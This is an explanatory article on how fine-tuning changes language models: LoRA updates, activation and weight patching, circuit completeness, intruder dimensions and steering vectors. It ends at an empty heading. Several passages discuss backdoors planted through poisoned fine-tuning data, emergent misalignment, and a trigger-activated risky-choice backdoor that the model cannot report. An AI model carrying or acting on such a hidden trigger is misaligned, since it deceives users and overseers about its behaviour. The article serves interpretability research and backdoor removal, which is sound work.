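# Whether fine-tuning changes a language model through distributed circuits or isolated neurons, and how causal methods can test it

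## Neurons, circuits and low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is additional training given to a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It uses a much smaller dataset and usually has a narrower purpose, such as making the model follow instructions, refuse certain requests, or do one task well. Fine-tuning changes some of the numbers inside the model, called weights, but not its architecture. The model is called the base model before this training and the fine-tuned model afterward.

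A fine-tuned model differs from its base model only in its weights, so any difference in behaviour must come from the weight changes. It is much less clear which parts of the model produce the new behaviour. A few neurons or attention heads might be responsible, with the rest of the update hardly mattering. The behaviour might instead come from a great many small changes working together, in which case no short list of parts would account for it. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does by its internal computations.

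Whether fine-tuning acts through isolated neurons or distributed circuits affects how easily engineers can remove unwanted behaviour. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, start with a developer who fine-tunes on data of unknown origin. A small share of poisoned examples is enough to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, and backdoors can persist through later safety training. If the backdoor depends on a few dozen parts that do nothing else, an engineer can delete them and keep the rest of what the model learned. If it depends on thousands of parts that also serve ordinary instruction-following, any deletion large enough to remove it will probably damage the model. Even in the first case, deletion may not work, because finding and validating a mechanism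 does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Researchers call this vector, as it passes up through the layers, the residual stream. Each layer holds an attention module and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Both compute something from the stream and add the result back in. For a model with two layers the final vector is therefore a plain sum,

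h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂,

where h₀ encodes the input token and the formula leaves out a normalisation step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Because the result is a sum, one can ask what a single term contributes. The terms are not independent, though. MLP₂ computes its output from a stream that already contains Attn₁, so a change to an early part alters the input of every later part.

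An attention module runs several heads in parallel and sums their outputs. Each head moves information between positions. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly each position draws on the others, and its value and output matrices determine what information the head copies between them.

An MLP block processes each position separately. A first matrix maps the residual stream to a wider layer, typically four times as wide. A nonlinear function is applied to each number in that layer, and a second matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream. A neuron here means one number in the wide layer. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also uses this meaning, though it notes that the word can refer to a single dimension of any activation. The narrower meaning is useful because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual axes of the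 wide layer meaningful. The residual stream has no such axes, because rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

Individual neurons are awkward units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Deleting such a neuron to remove one behaviour may well disturb another.

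A component is an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron that an experimenter can intervene on as a unit. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that carry out some behaviour. If the model is drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, a circuit is a subgraph. The best-known example concerns sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads in 7 classes. One of their criteria was faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is patched out. They reported that the criteria supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

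### The low-rank update

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper method, freezes the weights and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here W₀ is the frozen d × k matrix, B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, just under 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the base model, and subtracting the scaled product later recovers it. This is convenient for experiments because the whole difference between the base and fine-tuned models is a list of such products, one for each adapted matrix.

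One can also write BA as a sum of r terms, each of which measures the input along one direction and adds to the output along another. In an ordinary adapter of rank above 1, these terms are not unique, so they can't be treated as the adapter's natural parts or used to locate the behaviour. Masiak and colleagues explain that for any invertible r-by-r matrix M, the pair BM⁻¹ and MA gives the same product as B and A, so the individual terms can all change while the model behaves identically.

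The choice of matrices to adapt matters for this question. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLP blocks, and their experiments led to a common default of adapting just the query and value matrices. Raschka, in *where to insert lora adapters*, points out that the experiment behind this default did not test adapters on MLP blocks, and that the 2023 QLoRA paper matched full fine-tuning of a Llama model only by adapting all linear layers. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, despite having about the same number of parameters. Practice has since moved towards adapting every layer type.

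An attention-only adapter leaves the weights of every MLP neuron unchanged. These neurons may still fire quite differently in the fine-tuned model, but only because their inputs have changed. Any "important neurons" that a study finds among them transmit an effect that began in the adapted attention layers.

### Ablation, patching and what they test

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and an experimenter wants to know which components are responsible. The crude method is ablation, which overwrites one component's output with zeros to see whether "Rome" becomes less likely. Since zero has no special meaning inside a model, mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this is still too unspecific. The activations reflect that the sentence is English,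 that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation breaks the answer if the component matters for any of these.

Activation patching tests more specifically what information a component carries. The experimenter first runs a second prompt that differs in one respect, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The experimenter repeats this for each component, or uses attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients. The choice of second prompt determines which components are identified. Using "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead would pick out components that deal with language. To study fine-tuning, the experimenter can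 also run the same prompt on the base and fine-tuned models and patch activations from one into the other.

The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the normal run shows which components are necessary, because replacing their activations breaks the answer. Putting normal activations into the altered run shows which components are sufficient to restore the answer. These tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit in which component C needs input from both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but breaking either one does harm. If C can work from A or B alone, restoring either one helps and breaking only one does nothing. Real models also have redundant components. When an experimenter ablates certain heads in the John-and-Mary circuit, backup heads partly replace them,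 and one study found that they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablating one component at a time can therefore make an important component look minor.

Sufficiency tests can mislead too, by making a distributed mechanism look localised. In another toy example from the same paper, a head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two to produce "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output recovers the answer, but that output was computed from everything upstream, including the head. The neuron therefore passes the test even though the mechanism extends well beyond it. For the same reason, a single late component that restores a fine-tuned behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is localised there.

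Masiak and colleagues apply strict versions of the necessity and sufficiency tests to sets of adapter units, for a behaviour that fine-tuning has added. A set is necessary if the behaviour appears on none of the held-out prompts after the set is zeroed. It is sufficient if, with the rest of the adapter zeroed instead, the share of prompts that lose the behaviour is within two standard errors of zero. The whole adapter passes both tests trivially, so the informative result is the size of the smallest set that passes.

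Studies that map a circuit in both the base model and the fine-tuned model also need a measure of how similar the two circuits are. They often use the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union. If two circuits of 10 heads each share 6, they contain 14 different heads in total, so the index is 6/14, or about 0.43, even though 6 of the original 10 heads remain. If the fine-tuned circuit keeps all 10 heads and adds 10 more, the index is 10/20 = 0.5, although no heads were lost. A low value may therefore mean that heads were replaced or only that new ones were added, and telling which requires comparing the two sets directly.

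### Where the two pictures come from

The localised view is the older one. Barez and colleagues trace it to the mid-2010s, when researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. For transformers, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* cites studies from 2022 and 2023 by Dai, Gurnee and others as evidence that MLP neurons encode interpretable features. According to *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025), Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues used activation patching over the same years to locate the modules that store factual knowledge. This early work mostly concerned what a trained model contains, such as where pretraining stored a fact, so it is only weak evidence of where fine-tuning will store a new behaviour. It did make it natural to expect that the new behaviour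 would be localised too.

A second line of work, from 2023 and 2024, examined whether fine-tuning builds anything new. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar to control which skills the base model had. One skill was counting how often the letter a occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, and made b occur exactly once more than a in none, half, 80% or all of the fine-tuning examples. In those examples, a model can get the right answer without counting b, by counting a and adding one.

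The fine-tuned model seems to have done this when the base model had hardly ever practised counting b's, since it performed well only on strings where the arranged relation held. With a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and reduced accuracy on the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the small added step a wrapper around a capability that persists.

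They found something similar in small models that wrote simple English stories and had been fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. One of these models still put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model whose pretraining data had no twists. After 30 steps of training both models to write twists, the fine-tuned model included one in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so the evidence that the capability had survived was how quickly the fine-tuned model relearned it. All of the models studied were small, and the finding of 5 to 15 neurons comes from a setting with a built-in shortcut. In a related model, a larger learning rate did change the attention pattern when the data contained no shortcut.

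In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) group this study with a 2024 paper on entity tracking by Prakash and others and a 2025 paper by Chhabra and others, and conclude that fine-tuning often strengthens existing circuits rather than creating entirely new ones. Their training method builds on that conclusion by finding the heads and neurons that favour the correct next step in a mathematics problem and updating only those. Accuracy rose by up to 11.4%, with as little as 1.59% of components modified. Changing a small set of components can therefore be enough to improve a skill, but this does not show whether the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning, which can alter far more of the model, are limited to such a set.

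Both lines of research are now historical, and their findings fit together less neatly than the two pictures suggest. In the counting experiment, the old mechanism survived, which suggests that fine-tuning adjusted it rather than building a new one, but the adjustment was in only about a dozen neurons. Fine-tuning can reuse existing mechanisms with a few changes or thousands.

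## What "distributed" can mean, and what the mathematics settles in advance

Whether a change is localised or distributed depends on what one counts. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with an adapter on its attention matrices, and the model now replies in French whenever the prompt contains the word "harvest". The weights have changed in every adapted matrix, across all the layers. The change may start to matter for the French replies in a single head in layer 5, which now copies a signal from "harvest" to later positions. Several hundred MLP neurons in the middle layers may pass that signal on, although their own weights are the same as before. The effect may become visible in the output only in the last few layers, where French words become more likely than English ones.

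All four answers could be true of the same model. A researcher who measured only one could call the change global or trace it to one head, hundreds of neurons, or the last few layers.

### Sources and mediators

A component is a source if its changed weights begin the effect, and a mediator if it passes on the effect of changes made elsewhere. For any adapted matrix, a line of algebra separates the two contributions. Take one prompt, and let x be the input that reaches the matrix in the base model and x′ the input that reaches it in the fine-tuned model. With ΔW standing for the scaled update (α/r)BA, the matrix's output differs between the two models by

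(W₀ + ΔW)x′ − W₀x = W₀(x′ − x) + ΔWx′.

The term W₀(x′ − x) is the change carried over from earlier in the model, after passing through the frozen weights. The term ΔWx′ is what this matrix's own update adds. An unadapted matrix has only the first term, and a matrix with nothing adapted before it has only the second. For any other matrix, comparing activations gives only the sum of the two.

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B with attention-only adapters and treated the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' residual streams as BAx, the adapter's own contribution. That holds only for the output of one adapted matrix whose input has not changed. By layer 38, the difference also includes the responses of MLP blocks and later attention layers to earlier changes. K measured a difference about 18 times larger at layer 38 than at layer 5.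 Some of that growth probably comes from these responses, so it is poor evidence that the late adapters contribute most of the change.

To separate sources from mediators by experiment, one has to move weights as well as activations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, did this with a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They give both models the same prompt, copy one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measure how far the base model moves towards an internal state associated with following the instruction. A direction in the residual stream defines that state: the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations with and without the instruction in the prompt. If F is the similarity of the activations to this direction, the component's score is

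(F of the base model with the transplant − F of the base model) / (F of the fine-tuned model − F of the base model),

averaged over prompts. A companion score replaces the component's activation instead of its weights, which is cross-model patching. A neuron whose weights did not change must score zero on the weight test, however high it scores on the activation test.

Sun and colleagues found candidate sources in shallow layers, attention heads in the middle layers that gathered and routed the sources' output, and later components that turned the resulting state into text. When they used the scores to decide how to merge specialised models, they got the best average performance of the methods they compared, which gives the scores some outside support.

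The sources are only candidates. The basic test transplants one component at a time, so it can miss a source that works only in combination with another. For an attention head, it transplants only the query and output weights, because several heads may share one set of key and value weights. If fine-tuning had changed the value weights instead, the test would not attribute the change to any head, and the value matrix is one of the two that LoRA users long adapted by default. The test could also miss a component that affects the reply without moving the activations along the chosen direction.

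Component A might affect the output only through a mediator, B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or dampens that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can tell them apart because it lets a replaced activation reach only one chosen receiver. Even then, the size of the circuit depends on the test. In their "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring two connections brings back the answer, but keeping the answer while corrupting everything else requires leaving three intact.

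### Spread over what?

A change can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. A behaviour might depend on one attention head that acts at every token, or on heads in every layer that act only at a trigger word. It might also involve thousands of neurons, all in a single layer.

A change along a single direction can alter one coordinate or many. Adding the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) to an activation changes four coordinates, while adding (2, 0, 0, 0) changes only one, though both vectors have length 2. The number of coordinates changed means little in the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, but it matters in the wide layer of an MLP block, where each coordinate is a neuron.

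A change along a single direction in the residual stream varies in every dimension, unless that direction has a zero component. Prasanth K reports that the activation difference varied in every dimension, and infers that it was not confined to a low-dimensional subspace. The conclusion may still be correct, but the observation doesn't establish it. Checking it requires counting the independent directions along which the difference varies.

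### What a rank-1 update changes

The simplest adapter has rank 1. Its update is baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, and the entry in row i and column j is bᵢaⱼ. With b = (1, 2, −1) and a = (2, 1, 3), the rows of the update are (2, 1, 3), (4, 2, 6) and (−2, −1, −3). Six numbers have altered all nine weights. But the update's effect on an input x is

baᵀx = b(a·x),

which is the fixed vector b multiplied by one number. For x = (1, 0, 1) that number is 5, and the update adds (5, 10, −5) to the output. For x = (1, 1, −1) it is 0, and the update does nothing.

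In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a and b together have 8,192 entries, and the update can change all 16,777,216 weights. But for every token, it adds a multiple of the same direction to the matrix's output. A higher rank r allows up to r directions.

If the adapted matrix is the first one in an MLP block, its outputs are the inputs to the neurons, and b will almost certainly have no exact zeros. The update then shifts the input of every neuron in the block whenever a·x is not zero. A researcher who counted the neurons that changed between the two models would find thousands whatever the model had learned, so the count is not evidence of a distributed mechanism.

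An update's low rank is not evidence that the change is localised, because rank limits how many directions the update can write to, not how many mediators carry its effect from there. Suppose each neuron fires only when its input is above zero, and the update adds 1 to the inputs of three neurons. A neuron whose input was −4 stays silent, one at −0.5 switches on, and one at 2 fires more strongly. In a full model, the new behaviour might depend on a single neuron that switched on or on the combined response of thousands.

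Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tried updates of this kind on a hard task. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 long worked solutions generated by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They put a rank-1 adapter on each of seven matrices in every layer, 448 in all, so each token produces 448 scaling numbers. The adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 58.1%, against 59.1% for full fine-tuning. The 73% comes from a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, on which the adapters added 8 correct answers and full fine-tuning added 11.

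Ward and colleagues then switched off the adapters one layer at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the greatest effect. The update covers the whole model, though unevenly, and uses only one direction in each adapted matrix, the fewest a LoRA update can use. That was enough for most of the gain, but full fine-tuning had no such limit and may use many more directions.

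### Why an adapter's inner coordinates are arbitrary

The r terms of an ordinary adapter are not unique, so they are not natural units to study. Inserting M⁻¹M, which equals the identity for any invertible r × r matrix M, between the factors shows why:

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

At rank 2, let the original update be b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ. One choice of M turns it into

b₁(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + (b₂ − b₁)a₂ᵀ,

and multiplying this out gives back the original. Now delete unit 1 from each version. The original leaves b₂a₂ᵀ, and the rewritten one leaves (b₂ − b₁)a₂ᵀ. Two researchers could start from models that behave identically on every prompt, perform what they describe as the same ablation, and end up with different models.

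The product BA does not depend on this choice, and neither do the r-dimensional spaces of inputs the update responds to and outputs it can write to (these have fewer than r dimensions if the product's rank is lower). To get individual directions, a researcher can apply singular value decomposition, which rewrites BA as a sum of perpendicular directions ordered by size. The result is unique up to sign when the sizes differ. But size measures how much a direction changes the weights, and a small direction may matter more to the behaviour than a large one. Another option is to change the adapter, as Masiak and colleagues do with TopKLoRA, whose nonlinear selection step between A and B removes most of the freedom.

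At rank 1 the problem disappears, because M is a single non-zero number m. The only alternatives to b and a are b/m and ma, which lie along the same lines. Deleting the one unit removes the whole update, whichever version the researcher uses.

A well-defined direction can still be hard to interpret. Masiak and colleagues expect it to respond to several unrelated things, because it has to carry everything the fine-tuning does through that matrix. They also cite a study that linked a rotation of b during training to the onset of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more generally. A later study found the same rotation when the training data were harmless.

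Ward and colleagues had a language model judge what their 448 directions responded to. It rated 22% of them as responding cleanly to a single concept, about the same share as for MLP neurons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on all 448 values together. An SAE is a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The judge rated 62% of these features as clean, which suggests that some concepts are encoded in combinations of adapters across layers. However, Ward and colleagues suspect that automatic labels often fail to describe what a feature does, and their attempts to steer the model along single directions were inconclusive.

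### Three mechanisms with the same gain

Suppose fine-tuning has raised a score on some behaviour by 100 points, and a researcher who has chosen well-defined units wants to know how many of them the behaviour needs. The table shows the results of three tests on three made-up mechanisms that could each produce that gain.

| Mechanism | Gain left after removing one unit | Gain from inserting one unit into the base model | Gain left after removing all units |
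|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twenty additive units worth 5 points each | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Two redundant units, either of which suffices | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Two units that are both required | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing every unit gives the same result for all three mechanisms, so it shows that the set matters but not how it is organised. Removing units one at a time and adding up the losses gives 100 points for the additive mechanism, 0 for the redundant pair and 200 for the pair in which both units are required, although the true gain is 100 in each case.

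Suppose the measurements can be off by 5 points either way. Removing one of the twenty additive units then produces no clear change, and neither does removing one of the redundant pair. If silencing single neurons has no visible effect, the behaviour may therefore be spread across twenty units or only two. A large effect is ambiguous as well. Removing either member of the required pair eliminates the whole gain, but so would removing any unit from a chain of 200 that were all necessary. Someone who tested only one unit in that chain could easily report that the behaviour is located in a single neuron.

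Insertion distinguishes a redundant unit, for which it gives 100 points, from an additive one, for which it gives only 5. It fails for the required pair, where each unit looks the same as one unrelated to the behaviour. The two tests together separate these three cases.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, study the same three arrangements, calling them ADDER, OR and AND gates. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, they find that searching by corrupting connections in a normal run misses parts of OR gates, while searching by restoring connections in a corrupted run misses parts of AND gates. Either search can recover ADDER gates in full. They ran both searches on GPT-2 small for the John-and-Mary task and classified each connection by which search had found it. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change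 in the model's output. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, but removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage.

The OR result follows almost entirely from the labeling rule, because a connection was labeled OR only if the corrupting search missed it. The contrast between AND and ADDER is more informative, but it depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If one circuit were much larger, some ADDER connections would look like AND or OR connections. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in this task mostly joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates tended to join components with different functions.

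Real mechanisms can combine all three arrangements, and testing every combination is impractical. Twenty units have 1,048,576 subsets, and 100,000 neurons have about 5 billion pairs. A search that needs fewer tests removes units one at a time, restoring a unit only if the behaviour suffers without it. If two units are redundant, the result depends on the order of testing, because removing the first does no harm but makes the second essential. This is one reason a behaviour can have more than one valid circuit.

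### Whether neurons are a fair unit

Researchers also disagree about whether single neurons should be the units. Many think they should not, because a model may encode a concept as a pattern across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns. A mechanism that uses one such pattern could involve a thousand neurons, so counting neurons would make a simple mechanism look highly distributed. This is the main reason much recent circuit research uses SAE features instead.

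Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute one part of this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They claim that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features if the researcher measures the neurons in the right place and ranks them with a good method. They do not deny that concepts can be spread across neurons.

They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which take "are" and "is". They ranked the units by an estimate of their effect on the choice of verb, kept the top few, and set the others to their average values. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations, before that matrix, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better gradient-based ranking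 method, RelP, closed the remaining gap with SAE features. Keeping only about 200 neurons then almost fully preserved the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them almost eliminated it.

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so 200 units is a tiny fraction of the total. It is still a lot for choosing between "is" and "are", and the count leaves out the attention heads. A circuit can therefore be sparse in this sense without coming close to a few isolated neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

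Another of their experiments gave a result closer to the idea of isolated neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. Changing the activation of one of these 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

SAE features have weaknesses too. The dictionary reproduces the activations imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret, and it may split one concept into several features. Masiak and colleagues add that SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, regardless of the effect on the model's output. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which SAE features were about as useful as raw neurons for locating causal variables. Neurons are also more practical for comparing a model before and after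 fine-tuning, because neuron 9,000 in layer 12 exists in both versions, whereas a dictionary trained on the base model may describe the fine-tuned one poorly.

The results from Arora and colleagues make neurons a reasonable unit to count, but they did not compare any model before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how fine-tuning would alter a skill that uses 200 neurons. It could change all 200 slightly, change three of them a lot, or change an attention head that feeds them without changing their own weights.

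## What changes in weights and activations, and along how many directions

The easiest way to look for what fine-tuning did is to subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, or to run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. Beyond describing the difference, several groups have asked how many directions are needed to capture it, and whether adding or removing those directions changes the model's behaviour.

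### New directions in the weights

Singular value decomposition, which can rewrite an adapter's update as a sum of ordered directions, works for a full weight matrix too:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures the input along one direction, vᵢ, and writes to the output along another, uᵢ. Its strength is the number σᵢ, called a singular value, and the strongest terms come first. The uᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vᵢ.

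Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed every weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They compared the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix with the directions of the base matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They call a strong direction an intruder dimension if its similarity to every base direction is no higher than a chosen threshold.

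Models trained with LoRA had intruders, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. This was true of RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on six text classification tasks, and of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on mathematics or code, where intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing strong directions, as did a LoRA adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics.

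An intruder can be a new mixture of directions the matrix already used. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them, so it would count as an intruder.

*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) attributes the contrast between the two training methods to how concentrated the update is. If an update of overall size 10 all goes into one direction, that direction has strength 10 and may outrank everything in the base matrix. If it spreads evenly over 400 directions, each has a strength of only 0.5. Xie and Alanwar calculated from each base matrix how strong an update must be before an intruder appears, and tested the prediction on 18 adapters. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of layers. Assigning every layer the median measured threshold of its adapter did equally well, but the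 formula also predicted which layers would have intruders. Intruders were common under LoRA but not inevitable, and their frequency varied greatly between base models. With rank-256 adapters, 91% of layers in Mistral had intruders, compared with none in OLMo-2.

The main effect of intruders on behaviour is forgetting, meaning the model gets worse at what it could do before fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, however, LoRA produced many intruders and caused more forgetting. Across training runs of RoBERTa on one task, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task.

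They then tested whether intruders cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. As a control, they weakened directions of similar strength that came from the base model, and forgetting increased. They also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruders accumulated, and the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model.

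The most noticeable change in the weights was thus largely a side effect, and the new skill did not need most of its strength. Ranking the changes by size alone would have led to studying the wrong ones. Because the intervention acted on every matrix at once, it does not show which layers the new skill depends on.

### Differences in activations

Prasanth K studied activations instead, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). K trained four adapters for Gemma-2-9B, with ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32, on 10,000 instructions with model answers, and recorded the change each one made to the residual stream at layers 5, 10, 18, 22, 32 and 38. K then trained a new SAE on these changes for each of the 24 combinations of adapter and layer, and compared the new SAEs with those in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the base model. The SAEs being compared each have 16,384 features.

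Gemma Scope's reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself in all 24 cases, so guessing "no difference" would have been more accurate. The new SAEs had errors of 34% to 65%. K infers that adapters write to a part of the residual stream that tools built for the base model cannot detect, which would matter for safety audits. Another possible explanation is that Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on whole activations and add a fixed offset suited to them. That offset alone could cause a large error when the input is a small difference. Consistent with this, the error was worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest.

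K also compared the two dictionaries directly. On average, the closest Gemma Scope match to a feature of the new SAEs had a cosine of 0.071. K compares this with an expected value of about zero for random vectors, but that is the expectation for a single pair. The best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067. K also took the 256 main directions of each dictionary and found an average angle of 74° between the two sets. For two random sets of this size, the angle would be about 77°.

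Both results are therefore close to chance. This may be because the adapters' features really are unrelated to the base model's, or because many features in the new dictionaries barely moved from their random starting points. Training two SAEs separately on the base model and comparing them would show how much mismatch to expect when the model hasn't changed, and K lists this as a priority for future work.

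A more basic problem is that K's fine-tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, even though the adapters had changed the activations at every layer K examined. A difference between two models may cause a new behaviour, but it may also be a by-product of training or something that later layers don't use or cancel out. Comparing the models can't by itself distinguish these cases, however many layers are compared.

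The automatic labels that Ward and colleagues obtained for the directions of their reasoning adapter also describe when a direction is active without showing what it causes. A language model wrote each label from the 64 passages on which the direction was most active. The directions were about as easy to label as the first 60 neurons of each MLP block in the base model, but they responded more often to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that mark a step in an argument. One was active mainly on the word "Wait". The SAE features included one for "Hmm" and one for the formula for the volume of a sphere.

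These labels fit what one would hope to find in an adapter trained on worked solutions, but they describe when a direction is active, which depends only on the vector a in the rank-1 update baᵀ. The direction affects the rest of the model through b. When Ward and colleagues tried steering with single directions, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength for a noticeable effect, and at that strength the model tended to keep interrupting its output with "Wait".

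### Adapters that act like one added vector

An adapter of rank 64 can write along up to 64 directions in each matrix, but it may use fewer. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which a model draws a conclusion that its fine-tuning data never state. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the riskier of two options without labelling which was riskier, and the model could afterwards describe itself as risk-seeking. In others, the model learned distances from a city called only "City 12345" and then identified the city, or learned the outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name and then described the function.

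An adapter on a single layer was enough for these tasks, and often worked better than adapters on all layers. Wang and colleagues recorded the vector that such an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter was therefore adding multiples of one vector almost everywhere, although their size and sign could vary between tokens.

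Researchers had long used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, as an alternative to fine-tuning. To test whether the adapter worked this way, Wang and colleagues removed it and added its average direction to the base model instead. In the function task, this reproduced the adapter's effect in early layers, though more weakly and less reliably. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, which matched or outperformed the adapters on the risk, city and function tasks.

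For cities and functions, the experimenters added a constant trained vector only at the tokens of the code name. They chose where to apply it, whereas an adapter has to learn this. Five training runs on the same function produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. A single direction may therefore be enough in each trained model, even though different runs find different directions for the same behaviour.

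Wang and colleagues found that a fixed vector, always added at the last token, gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind in the backdoor task. This task seems the least suited to a constant vector, because the model must choose the risky option only when a trigger is present. They left it out of their cosine comparison. When they reran the steered model with the last token's attention queries copied from the base model at every layer, the backdoor stopped working. Apparently, the vector changed what the last token attended to, and the model's existing attention heads then picked up the trigger. Neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, so the out-of-context part of this task failed.

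### Keeping only the constant part

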